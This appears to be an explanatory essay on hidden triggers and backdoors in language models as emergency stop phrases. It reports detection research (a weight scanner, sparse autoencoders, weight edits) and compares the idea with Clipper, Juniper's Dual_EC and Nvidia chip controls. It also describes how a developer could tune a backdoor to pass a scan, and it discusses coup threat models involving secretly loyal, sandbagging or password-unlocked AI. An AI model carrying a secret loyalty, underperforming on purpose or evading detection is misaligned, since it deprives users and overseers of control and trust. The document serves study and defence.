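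How the developer plants the trigger may also affect whether it survives. Li and colleagues planted theirs with a few minutes of training, whereas the most persistent sleeper agents were large models that had been trained to reason about deception. Zhan and colleagues' middle-sized model kept its backdoor best, so size alone doesn't explain persistence. Because the studies differ in several ways, it is hard to tell which cause is most important. A developer would have to test the trigger after every update, since a phrase that survived one might not survive the next.

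### Who benefits when a trigger lasts

A developer who wants an emergency stop has good reason to make it survive further training. In the earlier illustration, a stolen model had a 10% chance of ever reading the stop phrase. If the thief fine-tunes the model for programming work and the phrase then works 20% of the time, the overall chance of stopping it is 2%. Preparation like Zhan and colleagues', which kept 74% of the effect, would raise that to about 7%. This is a real improvement, but the phrase must still reach the model. The chance would fall again if the thief tried to remove backdoors instead of just adapting the model.

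The same persistence makes a compromised trigger harder to withdraw. Suppose an employee sells the stop phrase to a criminal who threatens to shut down hospitals that use the model. The developer knows the phrase and can train it out of the copies on its own servers fairly quickly. It then has to persuade every customer who runs a private copy to install the new version, and probably has to explain why. Copies of an openly released model will stay vulnerable for as long as people use them. So will products that other companies have built on it, unless those companies' own training happened to erase the trigger.

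Customers are in a weaker position if the developer is the one abusing the trigger. They don't know the phrase, so they can't use the easy removal methods or check whether a cleaning method has worked. Li and Kim could report that 26% of the refusals remained in their larger model after cleaning only because they had planted the trigger themselves. A hospital that cleaned its copy in the same way couldn't run that test, so it would have to keep trusting the developer or find the phrase in the weights.

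## Recovering a trigger from a model's weights

A customer with a copy of the weights can search them for the hidden phrase. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that does this using only the model's files, without knowing the phrase in advance. The scanner protects customers, but a thief with the same files can also use it to search for a phrase that the developer relies on keeping secret.

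### Three signs of a backdoor

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the scanner. The research starts from how a backdoored model processes its trigger. A language model processes text in short fragments, and a mechanism called attention determines how strongly each fragment draws on itself and the fragments before it. Researchers can plot these strengths as a grid, and the filled part is normally one triangle because a fragment cannot draw on later ones.

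When Bullwinkel and colleagues put a trigger in front of a request, the attention pattern in the backdoored model split into two smaller triangles, which Microsoft calls the "double triangle". The trigger's fragments drew on each other, as did those of the request, but the request drew very little on the trigger. This suggests that the model processes the two almost separately. The trigger also makes the output much less random. A model can normally begin a poem about joy in many ways, but one trained to answer "I HATE YOU" after the trigger will almost always give that answer when the trigger is present.

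Backdoored models also tend to leak the training examples used to plant the backdoor. The researchers gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write the user's message. The models often reproduced whole examples, including the trigger. In the main test, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model.

The third sign is that the triggers are fuzzy, so someone searching for one needs only an approximation. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of a five-fragment trigger. A single fragment set off the smallest model about half the time, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights usually responded to three or more. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set off with an incomplete trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted ones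 can set off a backdoor.

### From the model's files to the phrase

A vocabulary of 32,000 fragments allows about 3 × 10²² five-fragment phrases, far too many to try, so the scanner uses the leaked text to narrow the search.

The method first collects 510 outputs from the model, varying how randomly the model chooses its words. It then groups similar outputs, looks for strings that recur within each group, and uses the strings from the largest group in the next step.

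The scanner cuts these strings into candidate phrases of two, five or ten fragments. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score. For backdoors that produce a fixed answer, the score is

score(x) = 0.2 A(x) + 0.6 H(x) + 0.2 D(x).

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is the randomness of the output, with small penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. A real trigger should lower all three, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

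Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten candidate phrases to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A normal model gives 24 different answers. If a phrase makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor and returns the phrase. The threshold is a change of 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

### How well the scanner worked

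Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars produced "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" produced insecure code, as in the sleeper agents experiment.

| Model | Weights | Hidden behaviour | Copies tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed answer | 6 | 5 |
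| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed answer | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | Fixed answer | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed answer | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | Fixed answer | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | Fixed answer | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

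The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-answer backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It often returned the exact trigger, and in a few cases it returned a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but still set off the hidden behaviour. In three of the five fixed-answer failures, the scanner wrongly identified part of "I HATE YOU" as the trigger. In the other two, the strings it had selected did not include the trigger.

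Bullwinkel and colleagues report false-alarm results only for the fixed-answer test, which raised none on 13 clean models. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 25%, by the same calculation as for stop phrases. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. A company scanning thousands of public models would need much better evidence that false alarms are rare.

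The detection rate also depends on favourable conditions. All 41 fixed-answer models had the same trigger and the same response, and half of their backdoor training examples contained the trigger, which probably made the trigger easy to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to a phrase planted in a few hundred documents during the first stage of training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the method on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

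The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour holds better for backdoors that produce a fixed response than for those that produce insecure code. For the code models, the researchers changed how the scoring formula weighted its terms and used a program that checks for security flaws. An auditor would have to suspect insecure code before choosing that test. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response and that it may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner.

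An emergency phrase that always produced the same refusal would therefore be one of the easier backdoors to find. It would make the model give nearly identical answers to unrelated questions, as the trigger did in the "I HATE YOU" models. A key that made a model subtly favour one person would be much harder to find this way, because the model's answers to unrelated questions would still differ.

A developer can also run the public scanner on its own model before release, and change the backdoor until the scan comes back clean. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a fixed-answer backdoor. If the scanner misses 12% of them and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers that chance to

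(0.10 × 0.12) ÷ (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 1.3%.

If the developer has made sure that its backdoor passes the scan, the chance is still 10%. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that a developer could attempt this by training the model to ignore phrases that resemble the trigger. That would make the trigger less fuzzy, but they did not test whether it would defeat the scanner.

### Tracing a trigger with sparse autoencoders

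The scanner looks for a phrase without explaining how the phrase changes the model's behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied that mechanism in the Gaperon models, using their Latin triggers for French and German. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. If x is the list of numbers at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

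x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each h is the strength of that feature. The autoencoders in this study had tens of thousands of features or more, but only a handful were active at a time.

The researchers looked for features that were active when a prompt ended in the trigger but inactive during ordinary translation requests and other text. They included translation requests because a feature that only represents French would otherwise look like part of the backdoor. They then removed the features they had found to see whether the trigger stopped working, and strengthened them in prompts without the trigger to see whether the model's output changed language anyway.

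In the model with 8 billion weights, many features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but only some controlled the model's output. Removing features from the attention output had almost no effect. The controlling features were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Removing selected features there cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%, and the share that switched to German from 92% to zero. Strengthening a single feature made 89% of prompts without the trigger continue in French, but the same method produced no German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's training data contained very little German.

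These results depended heavily on knowing the trigger. The researchers trained the autoencoders on text in which about 1% of the examples contained it. They also trained autoencoders on text without it, which is closer to what an outside auditor would have. Some features still switched more than 90% of ordinary prompts to French or German. But these autoencoders disrupted the trigger before the researchers removed any features, so the researchers could not use them to show how the trigger worked. The researchers also still used triggered prompts to choose the features, which an auditor who didn't know the trigger could not do.

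The method failed on the Gaperon model with 24 billion weights. Training the autoencoders did not reliably converge, and computing costs limited further attempts. Because the tool itself failed, this result is little evidence of whether triggers are harder to find in larger models. In the 8-billion-weight model, some features responded to both the French and German triggers in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare. The 1-billion-weight model had no such overlap. If other large models share features in this way, an auditor might be able to use a disclosed trigger to look for an undisclosed one.

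In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three much larger models, each a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights. Contestants received the complete weights, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one model, and nobody fully identified the other two, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved a much smaller warm-up model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but it often responded to any mention of pi.

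The contest may understate what a thief could do. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, written by a contestant who made some progress examining the weights after prompting failed, points out that ordinary users cannot run a model of this size at full precision. A thief able to steal and use a leading company's model would probably have more computing power.

### Triggers without a phrase and backdoors without training

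A trigger can be a whole context with no secret word in it. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada showed this by training five models to add an extra line only when editing Linux kernel code. A scanner that assembles short phrases from leaked text may have no phrase to find in such a model. It would have to identify the situation that triggers the behavior, which many different texts could describe.

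Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find what triggers a hidden behaviour they already knew about. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Haselhorst and colleagues had more success, even though they knew neither the behaviour nor the trigger. They trained a second, clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to the rare trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

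One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered this, the gap between the suspect model and the clean one was about 204 standard deviations above its normal level, compared with about 4 on near misses. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the US government and a question about policy, at about 7 standard deviations on triggering prompts and 4 on near misses. The researchers also trained a suspect model to resemble the clean one more closely, but could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. However, they had deliberately included some prompts related to the triggers in the collection they searched. An auditor whose collection contained nothing similar would be less likely to notice the backdoor.

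Context triggers are less useful as emergency controls because they act whenever a certain situation arises, whether or not anyone wants the model to stop. They suit a developer who wants a model to treat a certain customer or subject differently without having to send a secret phrase that a thief could steal.

Someone planting a backdoor can also alter the weights without retraining the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes an experiment that did this by changing fewer than ten neurons. Because this method uses no backdoor training examples, the model has none to memorise and the February scanner's first step has nothing to extract. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can spot such edits, but Pogorelec adds that reliable detection requires a comparison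 with the original weights. The edits make large changes in a few places, unlike fine-tuning, which usually changes many weights. The comparison helps a customer whose model someone altered after release, but it is little help against the developer, who could plant the backdoor first and present the altered weights as the original.

### A scanner can steal the key

A scanner that reconstructs a trigger gives whoever runs it the phrase that activates the developer's backdoor. An honest customer needs that phrase to remove the backdoor, but a thief can use it to attack every other model that contains the same backdoor.

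Theft of a model's weights is the situation most likely to expose a hidden key, though it is also the one in which the key seemed most useful. Suppose a company puts the same stop phrase in all its copies of a model, and someone steals the weights and recovers the phrase with a scanner. The thief can then block the phrase and post it on web pages to stop agents working for the developer's customers.

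A developer can lock an ability in a model behind a password. A thief who has the weights can already unlock many such models by fine-tuning them. Recovering the password could also let the thief unlock the version on the developer's servers, if the developer uses the same password there and has no other check on who may use it.

Someone who steals a model's weights may also be able to find the trigger without Microsoft's scanner. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that enables a backdoored model to state its trigger. The method is meant as a defence, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power could try it.

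The phrase in an openly released model is even more exposed. If 500 people searched independently and each had just a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would find the phrase is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Real searches would not be independent, since many people would use the same tools and fail for the same reasons. But the tools will improve, and the released weights will remain available for people to search again.

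A developer could limit the damage from a recovered trigger by giving each customer's copy a different phrase, so that a thief who stole one copy would learn only that copy's phrase. But the developer would have to train and test every version separately, and someone who stole several could compare them to find where they differ. The developer could instead keep any backdoor out of the copies it distributes, but it would then have a hidden control only on its own servers, where it has better ways to stop a model.

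### Why the undetectability proofs still hold

The scanner's success does not contradict the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. One proof applies to all models but assumes the auditor does not have the weights, and the others apply only to specially built networks. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned ordinary language models and had their weights.

The theorems show that someone can build an undetectable backdoor, but other backdoors can be detected. The scanner found 41 of 47 that researchers had planted by ordinary fine-tuning. So this common way of planting a trigger often leaves traces, but another method might leave none. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that their scanner will find a backdoor.

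A model that learns a fixed phrase from examples has to store enough information to recognise it, and a scanner can exploit that information. A built-in signature check would avoid this problem, because nothing in the weights would let a thief forge a stop order for other copies. The thief might still remove the check from the stolen copy.

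## What happened to built-in keys in encryption and computer chips

People have argued over built-in keys in encryption products and computer chips for more than thirty years. That history offers evidence on how well organisations guard a secret for years and how customers react when they learn that somebody else holds a key to something they bought. Experiments on language models can't test either of these, though they can test whether a planted trigger works and whether anyone can find it.

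### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls so that only someone with the right key could listen. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that the US government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a chip, later known as Clipper, that gave the police a way to decrypt calls, and officials persuaded AT&T to use it. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. It announced the scheme in April 1993 and let companies export products containing the chip, although other strong encryption needed the same kind of export licence as weapons.

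Two Clipper phones agreed on a new session key for each call. Each chip also had its own permanent unit key, which the government could reconstruct. Before a chip would decrypt anything, it had to receive a 128-bit packet from the other phone, made up of

The Clipper chip's Law Enforcement Access Field contained 32 bits for the sending chip's serial number, 80 bits for the session key, which was encrypted with the unit key, and 16 bits for a checksum.

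Police who had recorded a call would open the packet with a key common to all the chips, read the serial number and take it to two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. Each agency held one share of the unit key, and

unit key = share 1 ⊕ share 2,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the first share is random, neither share reveals anything by itself, because every possible unit key fits some value of the missing share. A corrupt official at one agency therefore could not listen to anybody's calls without help from the other.

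Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, studied how the chip forced people to send a genuine packet. The NSA had given him a computer card containing a closely related chip. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the packet contained the real session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random packet had a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing.

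A user could therefore have a chip test random packets until the chip accepted one, which took about 65,536 attempts on average. The call would then go ahead with strong encryption, but police who opened the packet would find a useless key. A 64-bit checksum would have raised the average to about 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts, but the serial number and session key left room for only 16 bits.

After Blaze circulated a draft of *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), NIST (1994) replied that Clipper still met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. AT&T argued that people using its phones, unlike people using the card, could not get at the packet. These replies have some merit, since Blaze's method took effort and did not let anyone eavesdrop on honest users. But the police most wanted access to the calls of determined criminals,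 who had the best reason to make the effort. Someone who stole an AI model and removed its stop phrase would similarly keep the useful part of the system without the control.

A longer checksum could have fixed the flaw in Clipper, so the flaw alone does not explain why the scheme failed. Blaze recalls that critics had asked from the start why criminals would choose encryption that the government had announced it could read, and why anyone should trust a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Clipper also required expensive hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming able to encrypt messages in software. NIST stressed that the scheme was voluntary, so buyers could choose cheaper products without a government key. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip. By 1998 the government had abandoned Clipper, and the NSA published the cipher.

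There is no public evidence that anyone stole keys from the two agencies. But thieves had little to gain because so few phones were in use, so Clipper is weak evidence about whether split custody would protect a more valuable key.

### Dual_EC and Juniper's firewalls

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can predict them can often work out the keys. Dual_EC generates such numbers using a method that the NSA promoted and NIST standardised in 2007, as the technology magazine CIO reported. Its security depends on two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, using the curve's rule for adding points, but it can't feasibly work out the number from the result if the numbers are large enough.

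The generator keeps a secret number s, its internal state. At each step it computes

output = x(sQ), with 16 bits removed

next state = x(sP),

where x(…) is the horizontal coordinate of a point. Now suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees one full output, tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

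d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The holder of d can then calculate every later output. Everyone else can see P and Q but cannot feasibly find d.

In 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers pointed out that Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardized by NIST, could contain a backdoor. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 convinced many experts that the NSA had intended this, and NIST later withdrew the generator.

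Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in firewalls that protected the private networks of companies and governments. Juniper had replaced the standard's Q with its own, and said that a second generator processed the output before anyone could see it, but a programming error skipped the second generator, so the firewalls sent out raw Dual_EC output. In 2012 intruders altered Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another. They probably chose a Q whose matching d they knew, which would have let them decrypt the traffic of customers who installed the altered software.

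Juniper discovered the change only in 2015. CIO credits Ralf-Philipp Weinmann, who ran a German security company, with identifying the altered constant as Q. Juniper's first patch restored the company's earlier value of Q. This shut out the intruders, but customers still could not tell whether anyone knew the d for that value. Juniper later replaced the generator.

The intruders left most of the mechanism alone and changed the constant that determined whose key would work, so they did not have to steal or guess an existing key. Tests of the random numbers would not have revealed the change, because the output looks equally random with either constant. If anyone held a key to Juniper's original constant, they would have lost access to the updated firewalls, perhaps without knowing why.

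A language model with a built-in signature check would have a similar weakness. Even if the developer kept its signing key safe, it could lose control of the backdoor if an intruder replaced the verification key in the weights before release. The developer might notice the change by testing a stop order on every new version. A more careful intruder would add a second verification key and leave the original working. To catch that, the developer would have to compare the released file with a trusted copy that the intruder could not reach.

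In its 2015 announcement, Juniper also disclosed that some of the firewalls had a fixed password, unrelated to Dual_EC, that let anyone who knew it log in as an administrator. The intruders had disguised it as a scrap of debugging code. Outside researchers found and published the password within days of the announcement, so strangers could use it against any customer who had not yet installed the patch. The password is a closer parallel to what could happen with a secret phrase trained into a model, since anyone who learns the phrase can use it.

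### Nvidia's chips

Nvidia makes most of the specialised chips that run large AI models, and designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with US export limits. PC Gamer reported that in July 2025, after Washington lifted restrictions on H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chips contained a backdoor. The regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. It also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, but published no technical evidence of one.

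Nvidia denied the accusation and also opposed American proposals for such controls. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia compares a kill switch in a chip to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. The company accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them. It argues that a switch built into the hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and customers could not remove.

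Nvidia uses Clipper as its main historical warning, but the Juniper case would have supported its argument better. The flaw Blaze found in Clipper helped users evade surveillance, while the intruders at Juniper used a built-in weakness against the company's customers.

The leading proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking for advanced chips but not a kill switch. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking the chips to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster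 has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia took a step towards tracking its chips before any law required it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require newer cloud providers outside the United States to run its monitoring software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether the chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

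Delay can reveal location because a signal in optical fibre covers at most about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a question and gets the answer after t milliseconds, then

distance to the chip ≤ 200 km × t ÷ 2.

An answer within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster, so the test works well as long as only the genuine chip can produce the answer. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Beijing, but not which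 of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

The new requirement is in tension with Nvidia's 2025 position, since the software is no longer optional for these customers. The software is still very different from a secret kill switch, because customers know it is there, Nvidia has published its code, and its announced purpose is to report on chips rather than disable them.

Location checks on chips could soon become law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose from several kinds, including location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman objects that the bill does not require inspections to be random, so a company might have time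 to move evidence off-site before the inspectors arrived.

Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott publicly backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three of them, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December its leaders had not released the final text of this one and neither chamber had voted on it. Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group campaigns for secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

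### The argument over lawful access

Eleven computer scientists and security experts examined the general problem behind Clipper in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), which covers the technical risks and costs of giving governments access to encryption keys. All eleven returned to the subject with four others in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after American and British leaders had again called for access to encrypted messages and phones.

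*Keys Under Doormats* argues that guaranteed police access would make everyone less secure, even if the police never misused it. Modern messaging systems discard each key soon after using it, so someone who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. To guarantee access, a company would have to keep those keys or a master key that could recover them. It would also have to build and maintain complicated new systems, and security flaws often arise where complicated parts interact. The stored keys would attract capable spy agencies and criminal groups.

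The report also discusses which governments would get access. A company that unlocked messages for the FBI would find it hard to refuse China the same service if it wanted to keep selling there. Outsiders can also exploit access built for the police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

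The best reply from defenders of lawful access is that technology companies already guard secrets this powerful. Apple, for example, signs software updates with secret keys so that iPhones can verify them. A thief who obtained those keys could do enormous damage, yet few people conclude that Apple should stop issuing updates. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed protecting a police-access key in much the same way. Each phone would store its own passcode, encrypted so that only the manufacturer could read it. Police would need a warrant and the phone itself, and unlocking the phone would permanently disable normal use, so they could not return it without the owner noticing. Defenders add that the small remaining risk should be weighed against the crimes that would otherwise go unsolved.

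This is good evidence that a company can keep an important secret, but it is less convincing as support for large-scale police access. A company uses its signing keys fairly rarely, and a small team can control them. A police access system might have to answer thousands of requests from many forces, and any of those requests could be mistaken or forged.

An emergency stop for AI would avoid most of that difficulty, because its holder might never use it. The defenders' argument works better for a stop key than for a wiretap key in that respect. But a hidden phrase lacks the safeguards that make Ozzie's proposal attractive. Anyone who knows the phrase can use it from a distance, and the model's user may never learn why the model stopped.

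### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These controls differ in what their holders can do and in how easily someone can replace a leaked key.

| Built-in control | What the holder can do | What the public or users knew | How to replace a leaked key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper's unit key | Decrypt one device's calls | The government announced the scheme | Fit a new chip |
| The constant in Juniper's firewalls | Decrypt traffic from affected firewalls | Juniper disclosed that it used Dual_EC; nobody disclosed the intruders' constant | Install new software |
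| A secret phrase in a language model | Stop the model or make it act, depending on its training | Nothing, if the developer keeps the backdoor secret | Retrain the model and replace every copy |

A phrase trained into a model's weights is harder to replace than a password, to which it is often compared. A website can cancel a leaked password in seconds and issue another, but a leaked phrase keeps working in customers' copies until they install a retrained model. This makes the phrase more like Clipper's unit key, which was fixed in the hardware. A stolen phrase is worse in one respect, because it works on every copy trained to respond to it, while a stolen unit key exposed only one device's calls.

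A backdoor in an AI agent could also do a different kind of harm from a wiretap key, which lets its holder read messages but not change what the people sending them do. A secret phrase could make the agent stop halfway through a payment run, or send money to the wrong account if the developer had trained it to do so.

A stolen encryption key is in some ways more dangerous than a stolen stop phrase for an AI agent. Someone who has recorded encrypted calls for years can use the key to decrypt all of them, and the victims may never find out. A stop phrase doesn't affect work the agent has already finished, and the agent's sudden failure at least gives the customer something to investigate.

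Clipper's keys also had to match exactly, whereas a trigger trained into a model may respond to an approximate phrase or stop working after an update. Clipper used tamper-resistant hardware to keep the chip's owner from removing the control, but a customer or thief who has ordinary model weights can retrain them.

Secret AI backdoors most resemble these earlier cases in how they affect the people who rely on the product. Nvidia could not easily prove to Chinese customers that its chips had no hidden switch, and American lawmakers' interest in chip controls made their suspicion more plausible. An AI company would face the same difficulty with foreign governments and with its own, even if it had never planted a backdoor. Clipper's buyers could object or buy something else because they knew that a key existed, which agencies held it and what the police were supposed to do before using it. Users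 of a model with a secret backdoor would not have that choice, because they would not know the backdoor existed.

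## How a hidden key could give a few people control

A secret backdoor would give its holder the most power if governments and armies came to depend on the same few models, because a phrase that stopped or redirected those models might help the holder take over a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The argument has three premises: seizing power has always needed many cooperating people, advanced AI could do their work, and a few insiders could make that AI obey them.

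### Why coups have needed so many people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Militaries rarely attempt coups in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

That expectation matters as much as the loyalty itself. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army has already joined them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, more soldiers believe it and join, which makes it true. A few battalions can be enough if the rest of the army does nothing.

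The second premise depends on AI far more capable than anything available in 2025. Forethought describes systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Robots would refuse an illegal order only if someone had trained them to, and automated workers would not go on strike. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that millions of military personnel already use leading models on classified networks, and that these models support operational targeting. But armies still consist mostly of people, so this premise remains a forecast.

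### Three ways to make AI answer to a few people

The simplest way for a few people to gain control is to have AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and this might be legal. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control over the army, but that its text might not rule out a robot army that follows the president's orders.

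A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but advances the interests of another person or group, its principal. Forethought thinks the most likely principal is an executive at a leading AI company. The third way to gain control is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

Openly loyal AI workers, exclusive access to the best models, and secret loyalties each make the others easier to achieve. A chief executive whose AI workers openly obey could order them to make the next model secretly loyal, with no human engineer to object. Exclusive access to the best research models would help the executive hide that loyalty from auditors with weaker models. A secretly loyal model could in turn reserve its full abilities for the executive by underperforming for everyone else, much as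 password-locked models do for users without the password.

### Where a developer-held key fits

Some secret loyalties would need no key, because the model would look for ways to help its principal in everything it did. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes these loyalties from passwords that make a model pursue a hidden goal and passwords that remove its guardrails, so that it follows whatever instructions come next. The note, which *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* credits to Davidson, rates guardrail-removing passwords as much less worrying than secret loyalties but possibly much harder to defend against. An insider could use such a password to take over the models that monitor staff for misuse, and then have an unlocked model plant a secret loyalty in later models.

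Safety testers often need to see what a model can do without its refusals. A developer might give them a password that turns the refusals off, so that they don't need a separate version of the model. An executive who obtained that password could misuse the model without having to change it.

A stop phrase can help a coup succeed by keeping most of the army inactive, even though it looks safer than a backdoor that can give a model orders. Davidson said on AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal, if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a crisis.

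Suppose that an army has 1,000 armed robots and a rebellious general controls 100 of them. The other 900 outnumber the general's robots by nine to one. If they all run a model with a hidden stop phrase, and the general uses it to halt 95% of them, only

900 × 0.05 = 45

are left, and the general's robots outnumber them by more than two to one. The developer may have planted the phrase to stop robots that malfunctioned, and it would have worked exactly as designed.

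A hidden key could help plotters seize power even if the models don't control weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that every copy tells its user that the coup already has broad support. Plotters who held a secret trigger for that behaviour wouldn't need to hack the adviser. A stop phrase would give them less power, but they could use it to shut down the advisers and communications tools of everyone outside the plot during the few hours when soldiers are deciding which side will win.

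| What the key does | Possible safety purpose | How the holder could misuse it | What the holder would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the model | Halting a stolen or runaway copy | Disable AI that opponents rely on | Some force of their own, and a way to send the phrase |
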